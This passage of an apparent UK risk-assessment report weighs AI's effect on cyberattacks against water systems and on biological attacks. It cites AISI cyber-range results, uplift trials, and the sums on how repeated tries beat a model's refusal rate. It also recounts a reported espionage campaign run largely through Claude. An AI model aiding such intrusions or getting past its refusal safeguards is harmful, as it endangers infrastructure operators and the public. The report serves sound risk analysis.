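| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
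| Almost certain | 95 to 100% |

These figures show how confident the analysts are that a statement is true, but the statement often doesn't specify how large the effect will be. In May 2025, for example, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that AI would make it quicker to exploit known software flaws, and that this would "highly likely" contribute to an increased threat to critical infrastructure. "Highly likely" means the analysts were 80 to 90% sure of an increase, and the forecast would be correct whether the threat rose by 5% or tripled.

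The 2025 assessment is nevertheless more useful for the water scenario than the table, because it gives more detail on how AI would help attackers. The NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI-assisted research into software flaws. It said that attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It considered operational technology with weaker security, including the kind of equipment that runs a water plant, particularly exposed. It thought advanced attacks that were fully automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027, so skilled people would still have to take part.

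It also reported a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. An owner who leaves out that condition turns a warning about failing to improve defences into an unconditional forecast.

In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, announced a new judgement about legacy technology, the ageing equipment and software that many operators still depend on, but published accounts of it differ. *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), The Record's news report on his speech, says it is "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI tools to exploit known weaknesses in such technology across critical infrastructure. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, the think tank that hosted the speech, says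 they "will likely" do so "at scale". The first wording means a probability of 80 to 90% and the second 55 to 75%, and the second also requires the exploitation to be at scale. An owner should therefore work from the NCSC's own text.

In November, the NCSC published a second forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. According to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC rated it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure before 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, gave no probability and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

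Although the dates fall close to the end of the register's two-year period, an official would be wrong to raise the likelihood of the water attack to 80%. Ransomware that locks a water company's billing system for a weekend would fulfil the November forecast but fall far short of the register's scenario. An 80 to 90% chance of some AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure is compatible with a 5 to 25% chance of one that cuts off a large population's water.

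### Tests on simulated networks

Tests can supply the numbers that verbal grades lack if they cover the right steps of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to choose those steps systematically. They condensed more than 12,000 real instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, into seven typical attack chains. In each chain, they looked for the resource-intensive stages where AI could save attackers the most. They then assembled 50 challenges covering the stages of an attack. Models of early 2025 seemed unlikely on their own to give attackers a breakthrough, but the researchers found that existing tests tended to neglect evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping long-term access).

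The most ambitious tests since then come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks on which a model must carry out a complete attack, so a failure at any stage counts as a failure overall. They therefore resemble a register scenario much more closely than separate exercises do.

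AISI's spring 2026 tests used two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In December, AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
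| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the spring figures, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts for Zero Energy. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

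The improvement between the two versions of Mythos, from three successes in ten runs to six, could partly be luck. With so few runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65%, and six with about 26 to 88%. Luck can't explain the December results, because twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true rate of at least about 74% on that network, and the previous OpenAI model had failed every time.

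Zero Energy was also a much harder target than The Last Ones. It represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building it and that AISI expected it to remain unbeaten for some time. The NCSC helped design it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers modelled likely threats, reviewed the security and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find a route nobody had planned.

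GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI put the median cost at $168, so $10,000 would buy about 60 runs. This low cost may matter more to a risk assessor than the success rate. A state that could already break into such a network with a skilled team gains little from a tool that does the same thing, but it gains a great deal if it can now attack dozens of networks for less than it used to spend on one. Cheap computing doesn't remove the other constraints on attackers, who still have to choose targets, hide their identity and face the consequences if they are caught.

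Three features of the test limit what an owner can take from it.

Nobody was defending the network in Zero Energy. A real company may have staff or a contractor watching for intruders, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this could make a large difference. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its individual network attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. The newer model improved least on evasion, which Zero Energy didn't require, scoring 52% against 51%.

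A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Their perfect record is best read as the success rate of an attacker who already has a foothold, which is realistic for some states but not for an amateur starting from outside.

Finally, AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but it would be a weaker one against persistent attackers. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten tries would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk, so the true figure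 could be much lower. Such safeguards also don't stop an attacker who has stolen a model or runs one whose weights are public.

In its preliminary evaluation of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as support for a Critical rating. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and Zero Energy was a secure network that nobody was guarding.

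None of these tests measures uplift, which would require people to attempt Zero Energy with and without the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does allow the comparison with slightly older AI that a register update needs. But because the older model's success rate was zero, the comparison can't give an amplification factor. It only suggests that a model working alone can now routinely do something that such models previously could not.

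### From a test network to a water plant

An attacker who breaks into an office network still has to reach the systems that run a water plant. The NCSC tells operators to keep their business computers properly separated from this operational technology, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the other. The tests of AI's effect on cyberattacks cover different parts of the route from the office network to the plant.

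| Part of the water attack | Closest test evidence | What a real attack would add |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the office network | Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | Defenders, and less access at the start |
| Staying hidden | Irregular's evasion tasks, 52% | A long operation against people who respond |
| Taking over industrial controls | Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 | The particular equipment and layout of one plant |
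| Stopping the supply for months | None of these tests | Physical damage, repairs and manual operation |

It would be wrong to use the product of the first three figures, about 16%, because the results come from different models on different networks, the evasion score is an average over separate tasks, and no figure exists for the last part. The industrial result is also probably out of date. The model that solved Cooling Tower three times in ten is from the spring, and performance on office networks improved a lot between then and December.

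The last part may be the bottleneck. Water can keep flowing when computers fail, if staff know how to run the equipment by hand. The US federal audit office, GAO (2026), told Congress about an attack that forced a water system to stop pumping at one station for a time and operate manually. That disruption was far smaller than the one in the UK scenario. AI may help an attacker understand an unfamiliar plant or pick the equipment that takes longest to replace, but public tests have so far produced little evidence for estimating how much it helps.

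Still, a real plant can be easier to attack than the test network. Zero Energy had better security than many real targets have. Corman (2026) told a congressional committee that American water systems are "highly vulnerable" and blamed "over-dependence on undependable technology". A real attacker can also combine a model with human experts, try several companies and concentrate on the weakest, whereas AISI's models worked alone on a single network. It would therefore be careless to treat the test results as an upper limit or to apply them directly to the water entry.

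Some states may not need AI for the early steps of an attack. In his June speech, Horne warned that adversaries were establishing footholds in British infrastructure that they could use to cause mass disruption in a conflict. If an attacker is already inside, the chance of an attack in the next two years depends mostly on whether a government decides to order one. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their fundamental goals.

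### Attacks seen in the real world

Observed attacks are the best check on the tests, because the attackers face real defences. The most detailed public case comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In November 2025 the company reported that a group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

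Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work and public information labeled as secret discoveries, so the human operators had to check its results. The campaign is strong evidence that AI can increase the number of attacks a small team can run, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because spies want to copy data quietly and the water scenario requires destruction.

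The case also shows that the best evidence of AI's contribution is in the developer's records. Anthropic could estimate a share because it had records of what the attackers had asked its model to do. A victim normally sees only what happened on its own network, where skilled work by a person and by a model can leave much the same traces. A developer also cannot see attacks that use another company's model. In 2026 OpenAI said in a statement about Astra that the model "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models and data. That rules out one model, but a risk owner would need to know how much AI had changed the outcome.

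Attacks on water and energy systems became more visible in 2026, with or without AI:

- Polish authorities disclosed coordinated attacks on a heat and power plant and on renewable energy generators just after Christmas 2025, as TechRound reported.
- In the first quarter, 36% of the incidents in WaterISAC's *2026 Q1 Incident Report Summary* (2026) involved industrial control systems. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, included numerous unverified claims by activist hackers in that figure.
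- In April, EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, warned together with the FBI and other agencies that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting equipment at water systems and in some cases disrupting it.
- In July, water systems in at least seven US states reportedly suffered cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026).

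These incidents raise the baseline regardless of how much AI contributed, because they show that some groups intend to attack water supplies and can reach some of the equipment. An owner who attributed the whole increase to AI would be ignoring another obvious explanation, the state of relations with Iran and Russia. American experience also applies imperfectly to the UK, because many American utilities are small and municipal, while the register's scenario involves a company that serves a large population.

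The UK's own counts are steadier. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents (a figure ThreatCluster repeats) in the year to September 2025, or just under four a week. In April 2026 Horne again gave a rate of four a week, and The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) described it as relatively steady since the previous October. But most incidents were now traced to hostile states instead of criminals. In the year to May 2026, more than 200 incidents affected critical infrastructure and the organisations around it, and about 75% of them were believed to be the work of states. This total covers a different set of incidents from the 204, so the two can't be added together or read as a trend.

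The total could stay flat even if AI made attackers 1.5 times as successful, provided better defence cut their success by a third (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). The count also omits undiscovered intrusions and minor ones that are never reported to the NCSC. To isolate AI's share, the NCSC would need to know which tools the attackers used in each incident and whether the attack would have failed without them. An owner should therefore be cautious about concluding that AI has had no effect when the total is flat, or that it caused the increase when the total rises.

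The steady rate was reported in April, the same month AISI first saw a model complete The Last Ones. By November officials could point to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were discovering, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He may well be right, given how recent the strongest models are, but his warning is based on capability and the number of exposed flaws, not yet on attacks.

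### The balance of attack and defence

The surge in discovered flaws is partly good news, because attackers can't use a flaw that developers have already fixed, however good the attackers' AI models are. Horne noted that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, had patched more than a thousand in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

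A water company benefits only when it installs the fix. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they now need only days to exploit it. An office laptop may update itself overnight, but control equipment may be decades old or hard to take offline, and some of it may have no update available. According to experts cited by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, AI cannot modernise legacy software by itself, and errors could have severe real-world effects.

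For this reason the NCSC expected a "digital divide" between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

The divide affects how an owner should combine gains and losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten water companies. Eight are well run, and each has a 0.5% chance of suffering the worst-case attack. Two depend on old equipment, and each has a 1.5% chance. The expected number of such attacks is 0.07. AI-assisted defence then halves the risk at the eight well-run companies, while AI-assisted attackers triple it at the other two. Eight of the ten companies are now safer, but the expected number of attacks has risen by more than half, to 0.11. A survey of whether AI had helped the typical company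 would therefore wrongly suggest that the national risk had fallen.

Help for the weakest operators therefore lowers the register's figure most. Tisdale (2026) asked Congress to fund AI-enabled security tools for small utilities. More ordinary measures may achieve as much. Several utilities told WaterISAC that staff training and email controls had stopped increasingly sophisticated phishing, an activity where the NCSC's 2024 table listed some of the largest gains for attackers. A security specialist quoted by The Record advised infrastructure companies to worry about "defending from the everyday", because a routine ransomware attack was more likely to knock out a major service than an exotic attack designed to do so.

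## Measuring AI's effect on biological attack scenarios

The 2026 edition of the UK register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and another for a pandemic. A pathogen made with AI's help could fall under either heading, so an assessor has to choose one before estimating the risk.

### An attack or a pandemic

The attack entries differ in scale. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), which plans for emergencies in that county, lists the first two as smaller-scale and medium-scale attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from an earlier edition, includes scenarios for both a small, targeted release of a biological agent and a widespread release with catastrophic effects. The pandemic entry involves no attacker and concerns an unknown pathogen that makes up to half of the population ill. The UK government puts its likelihood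 at 5 to 25% within five years and rates its impact as catastrophic.

How a risk assessment should treat a biological attack depends largely on whether the agent spreads from person to person. A toxin harms only the people who come into contact with it, so an attack entry can cover the whole event. The deliberate release of a contagious pathogen may also cause a pandemic. The likelihood of such a release depends on somebody's intent and capability, which the UK assesses over two years under the attack entries, but hospitals would respond much as they would to a natural outbreak. It therefore makes sense to estimate the likelihood in an attack entry and rely on the pandemic entry's plans for the consequences.

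If the owner of the pandemic entry counted deliberate releases there instead, the entry's likelihood rating might not show AI's contribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a natural pandemic has a 10% chance in five years, a deliberate one has a 0.4% chance in two, and AI raises the second figure to 2%. An attack entry would move from the 0.2 to 1% band to the 1 to 5% band, but the pandemic entry would stay in the same band because its five-year total would rise only from about 11% to 14%.

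*UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK government's July progress report on the strategy of the same name, warned that AI and other new technologies were giving more people the skills to do high-risk research cheaply. Officials expected this to increase accidental misuse and create openings for hostile actors. Accidents complicate the assessment because they have no attacker and so belong with the five-year hazards, even if the researcher used the same AI model as a terrorist would.

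The UK's other assessments do little to connect these pieces. The Chronic Risks Analysis links AI to CBRN attacks but not to pandemics in its map of AI's effects, and it lists the expansion of engineering biology as a separate chronic risk. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers 22 risks, sorts the infectious ones by how they spread, and includes no deliberate attack. The agency left out "Disease X", the usual name for an unknown future pathogen, because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expected such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it had already described, which is reasonable for natural diseases but less certain for a designed one.

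### Why assessors rely on experiments

In its 2023 assessment of generative AI, the UK government listed physical supplies and hands-on skill among the barriers that remained for would-be attackers. There are hardly any past incidents to test this claim against, as an assessor normally would. According to the Cabinet Office, the UK has never had a large-scale CBRN attack, but it has had two smaller ones that challenged national security. These were the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko with a radioactive substance in 2006 and the Salisbury nerve agent attack in 2018, so neither was biological. The UK government has since concluded that Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a biological toxin, but a state's attack on one man doesn't show how much AI would help an amateur.

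The absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. A country with a 6% chance of a large biological attack each year would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going 50 years without one. Fifty years without an attack therefore doesn't rule out a two-year likelihood of either 12% or 0.1%, which are three bands apart on the UK's scale.

AI developers see some attempts that never become incidents. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and the company blocked them. An assessor can't calculate a rate from these cases because nobody knows how many would have led to a weapon, or how many similar conversations took place with other companies' models.

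Researchers have therefore turned to uplift trials, which borrow their design from medical trials. Participants should resemble the attacker of concern. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, for example, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people for their biological scenarios who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Researchers then assign participants to two groups at random, so that talent and experience are likely to be spread evenly. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI. The control group matters because much of the information a model can provide is also on the web. To keep AI out of that group, researchers also have to block the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

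Everyone then does the same task, which may be writing an attack plan, answering technical questions or carrying out laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Experts score the results without knowing who had AI, and the researchers compare the groups.

A well-run trial can show whether access to AI helped a certain kind of person do better at a certain task. It estimates the change in the probability of one or more steps in the multiplication used earlier. It can't show how many people would try, whether they could obtain materials or whether the police would notice them. It also reports averages, while a risk register has to account for the rare person who succeeds.

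### Early trials of attack planning

RAND published one of the first controlled trials in 2024. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed). The models were from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

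OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports at most a mild improvement in accuracy over internet access, and the improvement was not statistically significant. For a time, these two results supported the view that chatbots added little to a search engine.

By contrast, novices in Anthropic's 2025 trials scored higher with AI when asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report that the group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model.

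This is a rare case of a trial leading directly to safeguards, but an assessor shouldn't use 2.53 as an amplification factor, because it compares marks for written plans. A plan that earns two and a half times as many marks could be two and a half times as likely to work, or one remaining mistake could still make it fail every time. The samples were also tiny. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

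### Novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether a better plan leads to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

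The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. They handed in samples under secret identification codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the scorers.

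Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and a group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

With so few successes, the true ratio between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An assessor can conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but not that the models had no effect.

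Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

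That estimate is the closest thing in this field to the step factor that a risk owner needs, but it is easy to misuse. Applying 1.42 to each of three successive steps would give a combined factor of 2.9, and applying the ends of the range would give anything from 0.4 to 18. Yet the participants with AI completed the three core tasks slightly less often than those without it. The trial also left out several parts of a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never required participants to join the tasks into one continuous project.

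### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Many readers took the result as confirmation that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Specialists call such skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. The participants' own reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people can copy a technique more easily after watching somebody do it.

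In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, offered a different account, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on a task in which people had to make design choices on a computer before the physical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had credited 56 with the right choices. But many of those 56 had requested several options, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

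The success rate at the physical step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original figures. Much of the failure came earlier, at a step where the models had often given incorrect advice. The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. The cause of failure matters for a forecast because a lack of hands-on skill might hold back novices for years however much AI improves, whereas advice gets better with each new model. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

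In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio had already challenged the idea that inexperience is a dependable defence. They point out that tacit knowledge ranges from handling liquids accurately, which people learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing an undocumented failure, which takes years. They think security experts rely too heavily on the first kind. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. However, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy. Basic skills may be within most people's reach, but combining them reliably was evidently much harder.

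### Novices at a computer

The largest reported gains come from tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for some sets. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers assigned each of the other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to work either with AI or without it.

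Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, from 1:19 (a 5% chance) to roughly 1:5 (a 17% chance). The probability rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is the figure that a calculation multiplying probabilities would use.

The size of the effect varied widely between tests:

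| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task on DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The last row shows how much AI's measured effect depends on the baseline. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper containing the method for the virology problem, so the control group didn't have to find it, and AI no longer helped.

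The first test in the table, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a benchmark, or fixed set of questions for comparing models, that covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers found that the leading model of early 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Headlines about AI outperforming virologists usually refer to results of this kind.

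A benchmark score measures what a model can answer when an expert has written the question. Uplift also depends on the user, who has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a model working alone scored 49.2% on a test of molecular biology. Novices using models scored 25.3%, about half as much, because they ignored good answers or chose bad ones.

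Experts with internet access scored 22.2% on the virology test, lower than novices with AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The test also covers only written problems. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to dangerous biological requests, treats the virology test as one step towards assessing laboratory work, and uplift trials as the direct test of whether AI changes what people can do.

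### Trials from later in 2026

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, published a trial in July that an assessor could use more easily. They asked non-experts to plan attacks capable of causing at least 100 casualties. One group planned with a model from the start, a second planned without one, and a third wrote a plan unaided and revised it with the model the next day. This let the researchers measure separately how much a model helps people create a plan and how much it helps them improve one.

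Their scoring also resembles that of a risk register. Specialists estimated the percentage chance that each stage of a plan would succeed, from obtaining resources to delivering the weapon. A second panel judged operational matters, including the chance that the security services would stop the plot. Of the four areas tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans. Reviewers rated instructions in plans across the different areas as expert quality, so some biological plans may have reached that level, but the model did not improve them enough over public tools to meet the researchers' threshold. The probabilities are opinions about written plans, and the result applies to one company's model before release.

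The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a planning trial that compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model. The sample was too small for a statistically significant result, and the trial involved no laboratory work. More importantly for a government, both groups had an AI model, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped compared with no AI. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

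### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement, since GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2025. But the sharpest contrast is between the studies by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues, which both used models from around the middle of 2025 and differed mainly in the task. Active Site found no significant improvement in completing laboratory work, while Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy more than tripled.

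The participants also differed. Active Site recruited mostly undergraduates and gave them four hours of training in using AI, while many of Zhang and colleagues' participants could program and some had tested language models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra practice with AI would not obviously help.

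A study's relevance to a risk register depends partly on whether its models had safeguards. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, much like an attacker who has an open model or has bypassed a company's filters. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them. That figure is a poor guide to how a company's filters would treat someone who asked for help with a weapon today, because the study used academic test questions and models released before some of the stricter protections. A risk owner needs a separate estimate of how many attackers can get an unrestricted model.

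The age of the evidence matters most when an owner is estimating the next two years rather than explaining past results. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports tests by AISI in which models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to carry out a complete DNA design task. The old 1.42 estimate is best treated as a starting point, since it is probably too low for current models and nobody has published a laboratory trial large enough to show by how much.

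An outside panel should also know who produced and funded this evidence. SecureBio took part in the study of computer tasks, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, so these are not three independent reasons for concern. The Active Site trial, often cited as reassurance, received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, though its funders had no authority over the design. Active Site registered the trial's main outcome in advance, which makes it hard to pick a convenient result afterwards.

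### Biological design tools

All of these trials involve general-purpose models and people with little experience, so they address whether AI could let more people carry out a known kind of attack. Biological design tools might instead make the worst possible attack more harmful, if used by someone with a laboratory and years of training. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, to predict how a change will affect an organism or to propose new designs.

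The same tools are valuable to public health. The UK Health Security Agency uses some to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might infect people. In principle, a tool that predicts which pathogens are dangerous can also help someone looking for a dangerous one. Because the tools have both uses, governments hesitate to restrict them as they would a weapon.

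Design tools would affect the register's estimate of impact more than its estimate of likelihood, but the impact scoring leaves little room to reflect this. The pandemic entry already has the highest impact score. In the UKHSA assessment, the top category for deaths begins at 5,001, so outbreaks that killed 6,000 and 600,000 people would get the same score for deaths. A more dangerous pathogen, such as one that made existing vaccines useless, could change a scenario's description without changing any of its scores. It might also go beyond what officials accept as a reasonable worst case.

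Trials with novices can't measure this effect, and the most direct way for a trial with experts to prove that a tool had helped design a dangerous pathogen would be to create the pathogen. Researchers instead test predictions on a computer. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), for instance, examines the biosecurity risk of AI agents that design mutations, and it cites two 2026 RAND assessments of whether agents can operate specialised biological tools.

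Agents could remove the distinction between the two kinds of AI. Design tools normally require a user who understands both biology and software. If an agent can choose the right tool, run it and interpret the output, someone with much less training could use these tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have done better than the typical expert on tests of DNA design and laboratory automation. Automated laboratories could similarly reduce the need for hands-on skill, although an attacker would still have to gain access to one and get past its operators.

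Official assessments do not yet quantify these developments. In its July report, the UK government says that AI and biology are converging rapidly and that technology is advancing faster than policy can adapt. It plans to consider options for legislation on the dangers of "AI-enabled biological capabilities", and AISI is to publish a second report on trends in what models can do. Without an official figure for the effect, a risk owner could still defensibly raise the estimated likelihood of a smaller attack slightly because of the trials, and widen the range of uncertainty around a larger one because of design tools.

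On the defensive side, the government reports that a team at Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which aims to protect against whole families of viruses. If this approach works in people, it could shorten the most dangerous phase of an outbreak, whatever its origin. But a vaccine must go through testing, manufacture and distribution before it can reduce harm, and the attack entry covers only the next two years.

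Companies that make synthetic DNA could help within that period by screening orders and customers for signs of danger. Screening takes place when an attacker tries to obtain materials, so it can stop them however good a chatbot's advice was. The UK has issued guidance on screening and intends to decide by summer 2027 whether to give it legal force.

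## Measuring AI's effect on disinformation and election interference

AI's effect on elections is harder to score than its effect on cyberattacks or biological attacks. An assessor can tell when a water supply has failed or when people are falling ill from a pathogen. It is much harder to tell when somebody has interfered in an election, and harder still to tell whether the interference changed anything.

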